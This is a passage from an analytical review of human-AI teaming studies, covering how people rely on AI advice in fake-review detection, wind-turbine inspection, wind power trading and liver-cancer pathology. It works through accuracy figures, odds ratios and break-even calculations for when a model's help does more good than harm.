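Participants could have got 26 reviews right without knowing anything about fake reviews, but those with descriptions got fewer right than the AI, which got 22. The midpoint of the interval for their gain over people without the AI is 14 points, which puts them at about 70%, or 21 reviews. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 literature review, reports very similar figures for what may be the same task: 55% for people alone, 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together.

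Most of the shortfall probably came from the reviews without a warning. If people alone did about as well in the main group as they did overall, those with descriptions got about 15 of its 20 reviews right, 4 fewer than the AI. That leaves between 5 and 6 right among the other 10, about as many as they would have got by their own judgement and roughly 1 fewer than by reversing the AI's answers. They seem to have taken "20% accurate" as a reason to ignore the AI rather than to choose the opposite answer.

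Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions weren't actionable enough, because participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. But with only two possible answers, knowing that the AI is probably wrong is enough to decide both whether to override it and what to answer instead. One better explanation is that reversing the AI sometimes means giving an answer that contradicts both the AI's label and the person's own judgement. Suppose a review with many exclamation marks seems genuine to the participant, and the AI also labels it genuine. With a base rate of 50%, the odds that it is genuine are 20/80 from the AI's label and 56/44 from the participant's judgement. If the two are independent, the combined odds are about 0.32, a probability of 24%. The participant should answer "deceptive", but few people would feel comfortable doing so.

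Participants may also have reasonably doubted the description. A developer who knew that the model was wrong about 80% of reviews with many exclamation marks could program the software to display the opposite label for them, without retraining the model. In a two-way task, descriptions are therefore most useful when the model is weak but still better than chance. If it were right on 60% of short reviews, a description could at best lead people to rely on their own judgement. Participants who were right 56% of the time would have done better to follow the model.

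### How people read a stated accuracy

Another possibility is that people react more to the presence of an accuracy figure than to its size. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) used hotel reviews from the same collection and a real model that was right on 87% of them. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

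| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews with known answers | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Stating the model's accuracy had a large effect, whether the figure was true or false. Even when the screen gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin flip, people followed the model more often than when it gave none. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered the share of labels people followed by about 10% and brought their accuracy back to about the level they reached with the label alone.

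These statements described the model as a whole, so people might treat a figure for one kind of review differently. Still, the result suggests an easy change to the descriptions Cabrera and colleagues used. Telling people that the model is "wrong on 8 out of 10 reviews like this one" might persuade more of them to choose the opposite answer than "20% accurate" did.

Lai and Tan's figures also let us check how well people chose which labels to follow. With the heatmap, they followed 78.7% of the labels. If they had chosen those reviews at random, they would have been right on 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or 71.2% of all reviews. They got 72.5%, so their choices raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point. A behaviour description could help if it told people which labels to question, but the participants in both studies would have gained more by simply following the model on ordinary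 reviews.

### Finding the failures automatically

Cabrera and colleagues knew where their AI failed because they had planned the failures, but with a real model, someone has to find them. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, people had to describe an AI's weak areas for themselves after seeing examples, and only half did so correctly. Those who did later performed significantly better than the rest.

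Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method that finds and describes such areas automatically. It has four steps:

1. The researchers record people's answers without the AI and, separately, how often they use its answer when they have it.
2. A program converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then searches for groups of neighbouring cases where people would gain most from changing how they use the AI.
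3. A language model describes each group in words. The program looks for cases that the description fits wrongly, either because they lie outside the group or because they lie inside it and the description misses them, and the language model revises its wording.
4. A new user practises on one case from each group and learns whether they and the AI were right. The screen then displays the description, advice to use or ignore the AI, and further examples. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

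The first description of a group of photographs of empty motorways at night, for example, mentioned the road, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of traffic. The program then found a busy city street at night that was close to this description, and after further revisions the language model added that the motorway was uncongested.

This method searches for differences between people and the AI, whereas Cabrera and colleagues looked only for the AI's failures. This is an advantage because users gain nothing by ignoring the AI on cases where it performs poorly but their own judgement is even worse.

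The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs and saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a box around the presumed light. In the other, they answered exam questions in subjects from marketing to anatomy with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
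| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With advice on each case but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, people who had taken the lessons were more accurate than people who used the AI without them (*p* = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). They also took less time per photograph (5.9 seconds compared with 7.8). None of the other changes to how people worked with the AI significantly affected accuracy in either task.

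The descriptions may not have caused the improvement. Another group practised on cases chosen by a different method, with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. This wasn't significantly better than the score without lessons, so Mozannar and colleagues infer that the gain from their own lessons came from more than familiarity with the task. But they didn't test the 82.6% against the 80.4%, the comparison that would show what the descriptions added.

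Everyone in the traffic-light task, including the group without lessons, read a card describing the AI's behaviour: it was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none. Users can't apply these figures, because they would need to know how many traffic lights a blurred photograph contains when they are still deciding whether it contains any. A useful description has to refer to something users can see before they decide, such as glare or the length of a review.

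Mozannar and colleagues suspect that the lessons failed on the exam questions because the AI was so much better than people alone. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and these explanations often expressed uncertainty, so participants may already have had a good idea of which answers to doubt.

### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

Two years later, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons. They first used two measures to check whether language models have failures worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fall in a group of cases, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, so the model got at least a third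 of the group's cases wrong.

By these measures, the mistakes of the AI in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment were unusually easy to describe. It made 8 mistakes, 7 of them in the two weak groups, where it gave only 3 right answers, so the coverage was 88% and the error ratio was 2.3. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found only one skill on which GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, reached an error ratio of 0.5. That skill covered 11% of the model's errors. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which together covered 38% of its errors. A user who learned all of these descriptions would still not be warned about most of either model's mistakes.

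The AI can still be worth using on problems where its error ratio is 0.5. It gets two thirds of them right, so anyone who would get fewer right alone would do better to keep using it.

The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could recover the groups they had found. Another language model rated how well each generated description matched a known failure, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. The method by Mozannar and colleagues averaged between 2.4 and 3.1 in seven tests. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages from 2.9 to 4.5. Participants in the exam task may therefore have studied inaccurate descriptions. The comparison is a little unfair to the Mozannar method, which was designed to find differences between people and AI and which Stringham and colleagues had to adapt.

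Finally, they repeated the exam study with a different measure. Instead of answering the questions, 20 people said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each one. They then took the lessons and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail (*p* = 0.0009). The lessons can therefore teach people when the model fails without making their answers more accurate, because someone who knows that the AI is probably wrong may still be unable to answer the question. The same could be true of the hotel reviews, where people had little ability to do the task without the AI.

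This evidence is encouraging but weak. Everyone took the lessons, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Some lessons also made predictions worse. On questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Participants in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment couldn't make this mistake, because the software decided when each description appeared.

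### Decisions that don't depend on judging the AI

If people find it hard to learn when an AI is wrong, an organisation could stop asking them to judge the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, including Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When advice contradicted people's first answer, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected most of the good advice. The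 second person, judging independently, sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right often enough.

The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so it takes more human work than showing one person the AI's answer. It also requires people who can do the task. In three comparisons, all on the hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation did better than the procedure. People alone were right on 51.1% of these reviews, so asking a second person to settle a disagreement was little better than choosing at random.

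## Allowing for the user's expertise: wind-turbine inspectors and power traders

Berger and colleagues' procedure depends on people who can do the task without a model, and in most workplaces some people do it much better than others. According to Won Shin's thesis, general maintenance engineers with little experience of diagnosing faults are doing more and more visual inspections of machinery. If a model could help them perform as well as specialists, a wind farm operator could keep its few specialists for the hardest cases.

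### What generalists and specialists gained

*AI-assistance for predictive maintenance of renewable energy systems*, by Shin, Han and Rhee, describes an experiment with 54 inspectors, for which the researchers had 2,301 endoscope photographs from 138 turbines. The thesis, apparently about the same experiment, gives the size of each group and whether *cognitive load*, the mental effort of the task, rose or fell.

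| Change with the AI | Generalists (34) | Specialists (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 24.6% better | 4.7% better |
| Time efficiency | 25.3% better | 6.4% better |
| Cognitive load | fell | rose slightly |

Shin and colleagues found no statistically significant change in cognitive load. Both groups thought the AI useful and were willing to use it again.

The abstract doesn't make clear whether the 24.6% improvement is relative or in percentage points. If generalists working alone cleared 60% of sound bearings, a relative improvement would take them to about 75%, and an improvement in percentage points would take them to about 85%. Specificity can't exceed 100%, so if the figures compare group averages, the generalists' unaided specificity was at most about 80% on the first reading and 75% on the second, which means they raised many false alarms without the AI. The time figure is also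 ambiguous. It could mean 25.3% less time per photograph, or 25.3% more photographs per hour, which is only 20% less time per photograph.

With the AI's help, the generalists reached a level not significantly different from that of specialists working alone, but with groups of 34 and 20, a test can easily miss a gap of half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of inspectors' specificity was 10 points, the assisted generalists could have been 5 points worse than the specialists without the difference reaching significance.

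The abstracts of the paper and the thesis don't give the AI's accuracy on its own, so we can't tell whether inspectors using the AI did better than the AI would have done alone. They also don't separate the results for correct and wrong suggestions, so we don't know how often inspectors accepted bad advice. They give no figure for sensitivity either. The researchers would almost certainly have reported a significant gain in sensitivity next to the gain in specificity, so there probably wasn't one, but sensitivity could have stayed the same or fallen.

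If inspectors worked without the AI first, practice alone could have made them faster the second time, especially the generalists, who had more to learn from practice. If the AI was trained on other photographs of the same bearings, it would have performed better in the experiment than it would on a new turbine. The abstracts don't include enough detail to rule out either possibility.

### When fewer false alarms make decisions worse

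The missing figure for sensitivity matters most, because an inspector can raise fewer false alarms simply by reporting fewer faults. The table gives results for a hypothetical inspector who examines 1,000 photographs, 200 of them of faulty bearings. Specificity rises from 0.60 to 0.75, close to the generalists' gain if that gain was relative. The last two columns give the total cost under two sets of prices.

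| | Sensitivity | Missed faults | False alarms | Accuracy | Miss costs 9, false alarm 1 | Miss costs 2, false alarm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.90 | 20 | 320 | 66% | 500 | 1,000 |
| With the model, same sensitivity | 0.90 | 20 | 200 | 78% | 380 | 640 |
| With the model, lower sensitivity | 0.80 | 40 | 200 | 76% | 560 | 680 |

In the last row, the inspector is right more often than before and sends out 120 fewer crews unnecessarily. But when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the total cost rises because the inspector misses 20 more faults. At those prices, the change stops saving money once the inspector misses 13 or 14 more faults, a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to about 0.83. At the offshore prices in the last column, where a miss is cheap, the same change cuts the total cost by about a third.

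A ratio of nine to one is plausible. Stammler, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *AI enhanced fault indicators vs. classical bearing monitoring*, cite an average of €230,000 for a major gearbox repair on turbines of 2 to 4 megawatts. If one in ten missed faults led to such a repair, and earlier detection would have prevented it, a miss would cost €23,000 on average, excluding lost electricity. For an operator who estimates the cost of a wasted visit at €2,500, a miss would then cost about nine times as much.

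The result also depends on how common faults are. If only 20 of the 1,000 photographs came from faulty bearings, the change in the last row would prevent 147 false alarms and add 2 missed faults, so it would be worthwhile even at nine to one. An operator therefore can't assume that a gain in specificity in an experiment will save money without doing the calculation with its own fault rate and prices.

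The experiment also differs from a wind farm because its specificity figures refer to single photographs, while a crew visits a whole turbine. Suppose an inspector clears 95% of photographs of sound bearings, and each turbine has 17 photographs. If mistakes on different photographs were independent, the inspector would wrongly flag at least one on 58% of sound turbines. Mistakes on the same bearing probably occur together, so the true share would be lower, but the operator still needs a rule for combining 17 judgements into one decision.

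### Why generalists gained more

The generalists may have gained more than the specialists because they relied on the AI more, or just because they started from a lower level.

A short formula separates the two explanations. Consider only sound bearings, and suppose that an inspector who disagrees with the model switches to its answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. The inspector gains specificity by giving up a false alarm that the model doesn't share, and loses it by adopting a false alarm from the model. The difference between how often these two opportunities arise is the model's specificity minus the inspector's own. So

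gain in specificity = share of disagreements in which the inspector switches × (model's specificity − inspector's specificity)

Either factor can produce a large gain. In the table, the model's specificity is 0.90 on ordinary photographs but only 0.50 on those with glare, while glare does not affect the inspectors' own judgement. The figure for generalists comes first in each cell.

| Explanation | Specificity alone | Disagreements in which they switch | Gain on ordinary photographs | Change on photographs with glare |
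|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists have more room to improve | 0.60 / 0.85 | 50% / 50% | 15 / 2.5 points | −5 / −17.5 points |
| Generalists rely on the model more | 0.60 / 0.60 | 50% / 8% | 15 / 2.5 points | −5 / −0.8 points |
| Both | 0.70 / 0.80 | 75% / 25% | 15 / 2.5 points | −15 / −7.5 points |

All three explanations predict the same gains on ordinary photographs, six times as large for generalists as for specialists, but their predictions differ greatly where the model is weak. Under the explanation in the first row, specialists lose the most on photographs with glare, because they are better at the task but follow the model as readily as generalists do, and so give up more correct answers. An operator who believed this explanation should warn specialists about glare first. If the third explanation is right, the warning would help generalists more.

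Room to improve must explain at least part of the difference in the wind-turbine experiment, because the generalists needed the AI's help to reach the specialists' unaided level. That rules out the second row as a full explanation, but not the third. The skin-lesion experiment gives some reason to expect differences in reliance as well. Beginners often accepted advice that contradicted a diagnosis they were confident in, while experienced doctors gained nothing on cases where they were confident. The same question arises with pathologists of different experience.

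The formula doesn't account for the fact that a good inspector should switch more often when the model is right. Specialists might do this better than generalists, in which case they would gain more than the formula predicts. In Shin's thesis, the two groups also made different types of mistakes, and the AI helped each group where it was weak. The specialists' small average gain could therefore include a substantial improvement on a few kinds of photograph. For the same reason, specialists might learn nothing new from a behaviour description written for generalists.

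Average cognitive load can stay about the same if effort falls for one group and rises for the other, so the results for each group are worth examining separately. The rise was slight, but it affected specialists, who had the least to gain from the AI's suggestions. A specialist who already knows the answer may experience a suggestion as one more thing to check.

### Selling wind power before a storm

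An experienced inspector can add evidence to a model's output, but a trader selling a wind farm's electricity usually has less to add, because the forecast already contains most of what anyone knows about tomorrow's wind. The trader's expertise is more in reading the forecast correctly and knowing how much each mistake costs.

Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa (2021), in *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience*, describe a game about such a decision. A trader promises electricity in advance, and if the wind farm produces less, someone has to buy *balancing power* at short notice to fill the gap. The largest shortfalls can come in very strong wind, because turbines shut down at about 25 metres per second to prevent damage. In practice they can shut down anywhere between 21 and 27, because they react to gusts as well as to the average wind. The researchers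 assumed that the worst 5% of forecast errors cause 95% of balancing costs, so they built the game around these rare events.

Participants used real forecasts to judge 12 cases for an offshore wind farm, according to IEA Wind (2021), the international research programme that hosted the project. In each case, they first saw three *deterministic* forecasts, which give a single value for wind speed and power at each time, and chose to sell either all or half of the expected output. They then saw a probabilistic forecast and could keep or reverse their choice. This forecast came from an *ensemble*, a set of 75 forecasts that together show how the weather might develop, and appeared on screen as bands around the middle value.

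Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022), in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, give the payoffs:

| Amount sold | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All | −5,000 | 5,000 |
| Half | 0 | 2,500 |

Selling half earns 2,500 less than selling everything if the turbines keep running, but 5,000 more if they shut down. The decision threshold is therefore a shutdown probability of 2,500 / (2,500 + 5,000), or one third, above which selling half earns more on average. At a shutdown probability of 20%, selling everything earns 3,000 on average and selling half earns 2,000. At 40%, the averages are 1,000 and 1,500. Someone who sold everything whenever the shutdown probability was below 50% would make the wrong choice at every probability between one third and 50%.

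### What participants did with the forecast bands

The bands show the range of wind speeds for each hour separately, so they can understate the probability of a shutdown at some time in the forecast period. In any given hour, 80% of the 75 forecasts lie below the 80th percentile line, so if that line touches the cut-off of 25 metres per second, about 20% of the forecasts reach the cut-off in that hour. Suppose 15 of the 75 forecasts reach it in the morning and a different 15 reach it in the evening. The line touches the cut-off twice, which looks like a risk of 20%, but 30 of the 75 forecasts, or 40%, include a shutdown. A participant who read the graph carefully could still sell everything when selling half was better. The software could avoid this by counting the forecasts that include a shutdown and displaying "40% chance of shutdown".

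One of the published cases is similarly hard to interpret. The deterministic forecasts gave no clear sign of a shutdown, but in the probabilistic forecast, the 80th and 90th percentiles of wind speed showed the danger, and power dropped in the 10th to 40th percentiles. Taken literally, the wind graph suggests a risk of about 20% and the power graph a risk of about 40%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. The variable cut-off could explain the difference. Many participants wanted to see both graphs, or a single best guess inside the bands.

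Möhrlen and colleagues report that the probabilistic forecast improved decisions more in some cases than in others, but don't say by how much. In one case the forecast showed little uncertainty, so participants expected no shutdown and took the risk, which turned out to be the wrong choice. They may have confused the width of the band with the risk of a shutdown. A narrow band from 23 to 26 metres per second lies almost entirely within the range where turbines can shut down, while a wide band from 10 to 26 may contain only a few dangerous forecasts. The forecast may also have justified the risk and participants were just unlucky, since one outcome isn't enough to tell which choice was better beforehand.

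The game's results don't show whether professionals did better than newcomers. The organisers announced it to people in the wind industry, but participation was open and anonymous, and they kept no information about who played. The first account gives 105 participants and the later one 120. The results also don't show how well people would do with the probabilistic forecast alone, because participants had already committed to an answer before they saw it. Möhrlen and colleagues point out that people often revise their beliefs too little to change their minds.

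The researchers designed a second experiment to address both problems. Participants make decisions about a wind farm in complex terrain, such as hills, using each type of forecast in a separate block of cases, with the blocks in random order. They also state their confidence in each decision, from 50% to 100%, and report how long they have worked with such decisions, so the researchers could check whether experience makes people more accurate or only more confident. The experiment includes false alarms, cases that look dangerous but turn out fine, to test whether people who have just given up income unnecessarily take more risk the next time.

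Participants can play the game repeatedly under different nicknames and try different strategies. According to a WindEurope conference abstract, those in the first two experiments liked learning this way, although a game can't reproduce everything that affects a real trade. Practice with known outcomes may be especially useful here because a trader who deals with real shutdowns only a few times a year will learn slowly from them.

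### How far newer systems are tested with users

Some professionals can't act on probabilities even if they understand them. Möhrlen and colleagues explain that grid operators' energy management systems accept only a single value for expected production, so operators have to enter one number even when the forecast shows a wide range.

More recent research on probabilistic wind forecasts can show that a forecast is valuable without an operator using it. Bents (2025) fed forecasts for a 111-megawatt offshore wind farm into a program that simulates how a power system schedules its generators. Such a simulation can show what a forecast is worth if someone consistently applies a fixed rule to it. The game suggests that people won't always be that consistent, so the simulated benefit is better treated as a target than as a prediction.

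In maintenance, researchers can rate a system highly without asking whether it helps anyone decide. *Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance and Performance Optimization in Renewable Energy Systems* (2026) reviews 168 studies, selected partly by quality. The reviewers scored each study on its problem formulation, technical depth, validation, relevance to renewable energy and reproducibility. For top marks on validation, a study needed rigorous cross-validation (repeatedly testing a model on data held back from training) and comparisons with established benchmarks, but it didn't need to involve any technicians. Some of the 168 studies may have involved them, but the scoring gave no particular credit for it.

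Stammler and colleagues ran five tests on small bearings in a laboratory, comparing conventional vibration monitoring with an AI that combines many signals into one indicator of a machine's health. The AI gave a warning at about the same time as the conventional method in three tests, and significantly earlier and more clearly in two. The researchers expect a larger advantage in real turbines, where vibrations are harder to interpret.

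These tests measured how early a warning came, but an earlier warning is useful only if someone acts on it correctly. Stammler and colleagues acknowledge that reducing many signals to one risks losing information. A generalist who can't interpret a vibration spectrum may lose nothing and gain a clear signal, while a specialist may lose the detail needed to recognize a false alarm. To test this, researchers would have to show both groups the combined signal and the separate ones, and record which gearboxes they decide to open.

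## Measuring reliance when the model is right and when it is wrong: pathology and radiology

The usual measures of reliance can give very different impressions of the same decisions. Suppose a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue samples, classifies 100 microscope slides alone and then again with a model's help. There are two possible diagnoses, and the model classifies 85 of the slides correctly. The pathologist changes an answer only to match the model's.

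| | Right answers where the model is right (85) | Right answers where the model is wrong (15) | All right answers | Answers that match the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 78 | 12 | 90 | 81 |
| With the model | 83 | 7 | 90 | 91 |

The pathologist's accuracy is 90% both times, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect, even though five patients gained a correct diagnosis and five others lost one.

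*Agreement* is the share of final answers that match the model's, here 91%. The model didn't cause most of this agreement, because the pathologist had already given the same answer on 81 slides without seeing the model's. The 10-point rise in agreement is a better measure of the model's influence, but it doesn't show whether that influence was good or bad.

*Switching* counts only the slides on which the pathologist and the model disagreed at first. The pathologist switched to the model's answer on 10 of these 19 slides (53%), which is the reliance level in the framework of Guo and colleagues. The rate was higher when the model was right (5 of 7 slides, 71%) than when it was wrong (5 of 12, 42%), so the pathologist had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Switching produced no net gain in correct answers, but only because the pathologist had initially been right on more of these slides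 (12) than wrong (7).

The *weight given to advice* measures how far a person moves towards the model's probability. It requires people to state probabilities, but it picks up changes too small to alter an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reading mammograms gave reasons for the changes they made after seeing an AI's output. They cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI when they changed a rating, but mainly cited trust in the AI when they changed only their confidence. A count of switched ratings would miss these changes in confidence.

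In real studies too, a modest average effect can combine gains and losses. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, trainee doctors' accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points with AI. The AI led doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis for 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one for 1.5%, so more than a quarter of the changes between a right and a wrong diagnosis were for the worse.

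Some studies report only averages. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the average AUROC of three less experienced doctors rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI. AUROC here is the chance that a doctor rates a randomly chosen fractured hip as more suspicious than an unfractured one. All five doctors in the study also agreed with each other more, which the paper describes as a further benefit, but doctors who copy the same mistakes from a model will also agree more.

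### Eleven pathologists and two liver cancers

Kiani and colleagues reported what happened when the model was right and when it was wrong. Their pathologists had to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction affects treatment because doctors widely accept liver transplants for hepatocellular carcinoma but often advise against them for cholangiocarcinoma.

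The researchers trained a neural network on 20,000 small image patches from only 20 slides in a public collection. The experiment used 80 slides from Stanford University Medical Center, each from a different patient, with 40 of each cancer. The 11 pathologists each diagnosed every slide twice, once alone and once with the model's probabilities and heatmaps, at least two weeks apart. They worked without the patient's history, blood tests or additional tissue stains, which they would normally have.

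The even split between the cancers made the probabilities easier to use than they would be in a clinic. Hepatocellular carcinoma accounts for about 70% of cancers that start in the liver and cholangiocarcinoma for 15%. If a model that is well calibrated on an even mix gives cholangiocarcinoma a probability of 0.60, putting the real base rate into the combination formula reduces that to about 0.24. A pathologist who used the 0.60 without this adjustment would favour the less likely cancer.

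| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive-system specialists (3) | 94.6% | 96.3% | +4 of 240 |
| Other specialists (3) | 84.2% | 87.1% | +7 of 240 |
| Trainees (3) | 85.8% | 89.6% | +9 of 240 |
| Not classified (2) | 96.9% | 93.1% | −6 of 160 |
| All (11) | 89.8% | 91.4% | +14 of 880 |

Years of experience were a poor guide to skill at this task. The "other specialists" had practised for 16 to 29 years but hadn't diagnosed these cancers for at least five, and they did no better than trainees. The two unclassified pathologists had practised independently for only a year, but had seen such cases during recent general training.

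The model alone was right 84.2% of the time, less often than the pathologists. Across all 11 pathologists, the odds ratio for a correct diagnosis with assistance was 1.281 (95% interval 0.882 to 1.862, *p* = 0.184), so chance could easily explain the gain. But the odds ratio was 4.289 (2.360 to 7.794) when the model was right and 0.253 (0.126 to 0.507) when it was wrong. At these odds ratios, someone who is right 90% of the time alone would be right about 97% of the time with assistance when the model was right, and about 69% when it was wrong.

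In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Boppana, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) call this one of the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm. They also note that little prospective research since then has examined how pathologists behave with such tools.

Accuracy also depended on the tumour's grade, a measure of how different the cancer cells look from the tissue they came from. Grade 3 tumours are the hardest to classify.

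| Tumours | Alone | With the model, when it was right | With the model, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Grade 3 | 76% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

Kiani and colleagues suggest that the pathologists may have relied more on the model for difficult cases. The drop of 45 percentage points on grade 3 tumours, compared with 26 on the others, seems to support this, but the difference nearly disappears when measured in odds. A wrong prediction reduced the odds of a correct diagnosis to about 14% of their unaided level on grade 3 tumours and about 17% on the rest. A correct prediction multiplied the odds by about 5.5 on grade 3 tumours and about 5 on the rest. The pathologists may have given the model much the same weight throughout, and changed more answers on grade 3 tumours because they were less sure of them to begin with.

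### How often the model has to be right

These percentages can be used to estimate how accurate a model must be before showing it does more good than harm. If the model is right on a share *m* of slides, then

accuracy with the model = *m* × accuracy when it is right + (1 − *m*) × accuracy when it is wrong

Setting this equal to the pathologists' accuracy alone gives the break-even point:

*m* = (accuracy alone − accuracy when it is wrong) / (accuracy when it is right − accuracy when it is wrong)

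For its help to improve accuracy on grade 3 tumours, the model must be right more than (0.76 − 0.31) / (0.947 − 0.31), or about 71%, of the time. For the easier tumours, the threshold is (0.917 − 0.654) / (0.982 − 0.654), or about 80%. Kiani and colleagues don't make this calculation. The threshold is higher for the easier tumours because a right prediction adds only 6.5 points to an accuracy that is already high, while a wrong one takes away 26.

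The paper doesn't state the model's accuracy for each grade, but its percentages and totals are consistent with 75 correct predictions out of 110 on grade 3 tumours and 666 out of 770 on the others. On these figures, the model's accuracy was 68% on the hard grade 3 slides, just below the break-even point, and 86% on the easier ones, well above it. By the same reckoning, the pathologists made 82 correct diagnoses of grade 3 tumours with the model and 84 without it, compared with 722 and 706 on the rest, so the net gain came entirely from the easier slides.

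A difference of two diagnoses could easily be chance, and the break-even points are rough too. The 31% figure comes from only 35 readings of the same 10 slides. Its 95% interval runs from 18.5% to 48%, and that uncertainty alone could put the break-even point for grade 3 tumours anywhere between 60% and 75%.

The formula also assumes that pathologists working alone are equally accurate on the slides the model gets right and the slides it gets wrong. They probably do worse on the slides it gets wrong, since slides that are hard for a model may also be hard for a person. If they were right on 84% of the grade 3 slides the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the break-even point would be about 73%, so this assumption matters less than it might seem.

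A more serious problem is that people's behaviour may depend on the model's accuracy. Pathologists using a better model would probably learn to question it less, and its remaining mistakes would then do more damage. The calculation also treats both kinds of misdiagnosis as equally bad, although one might prevent a patient from getting a transplant and the other might lead to a transplant that shouldn't have happened.

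Despite these weaknesses, the formula is useful for planning experiments. A good model makes few mistakes, so a trial with ordinary cases gives a poor estimate of how people respond to mistakes, and researchers can deliberately include more of them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. A hospital can't use the average accuracy from such an experiment to predict its own, but it can estimate it by weighting the accuracies for right and wrong output by how often the model is right and wrong on its own patients.

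### Whether the pathologists used the probability well

The abstract by Kiani and colleagues also reports a statistically significant gain in accuracy when nine of the 11 pathologists are analyzed as a group (odds ratio 1.499, *p* = 0.045). The researchers excluded the other two because their experience didn't fit the study's categories. Both had done worse with the model, so excluding them was bound to improve the result. Even then, the lower end of the 95% interval is 1.007, barely above the value of 1 that means no effect. The exclusion may have been reasonable, but a finding that depends on it is weak evidence that assistance raised accuracy.

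This also weakens the paper's claim of complementarity. With the model's help, the pathologists scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unassisted, but for the full group only the advantage over the model is clear.

There is better evidence that the pathologists could tell good predictions from bad ones. Because they were more accurate than the model, there must have been more slides where only they were right than where only the model was. If they had switched to the model's answer equally often in both cases, their accuracy would have fallen, but it rose slightly. Assuming again that their unaided accuracy was the same whether the model was right or wrong, they adopted its answer in roughly 79% of disagreements when it was right and 37% when it was wrong.

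The displayed probability may have helped them choose, but the experiment can't show this because no group saw only a label. They might have chosen just as well using the heatmap and the label "hepatocellular carcinoma", or their own sense of which slides were difficult.

Nor does the odds ratio of 0.253 show that they trusted the model too much. It treats every wrong prediction alike, whatever the probability. Suppose a pathologist thinks there is a 60% chance of hepatocellular carcinoma, which is in fact the right diagnosis, and the model favours cholangiocarcinoma. With an even mix of cancers and independent evidence, the pathologist's odds and the model's simply multiply:

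| Model's probability of cholangiocarcinoma | Combined probability of hepatocellular carcinoma | Best diagnosis on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | hepatocellular carcinoma |
| 0.95 | 7% | cholangiocarcinoma |

A pathologist who defers to a wrong prediction with a probability of 0.55 has relied on the model too much, while one who defers to a wrong prediction with a well-calibrated 0.95 has made the best available decision and been unlucky. Both count as errors caused by the model. Separating them would require sorting the readings by the probability shown and knowing what each pathologist thought before seeing it, but the experiment recorded only a final diagnosis.

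The choice of patches also makes the model's errors harder to interpret. If a pathologist overlooks the most informative part of a slide one day and uploads a poor patch, both the model and the pathologist may err for that reason. In the comparison, the model would then appear to have caused the pathologist's mistake.

### Automation bias in medicine

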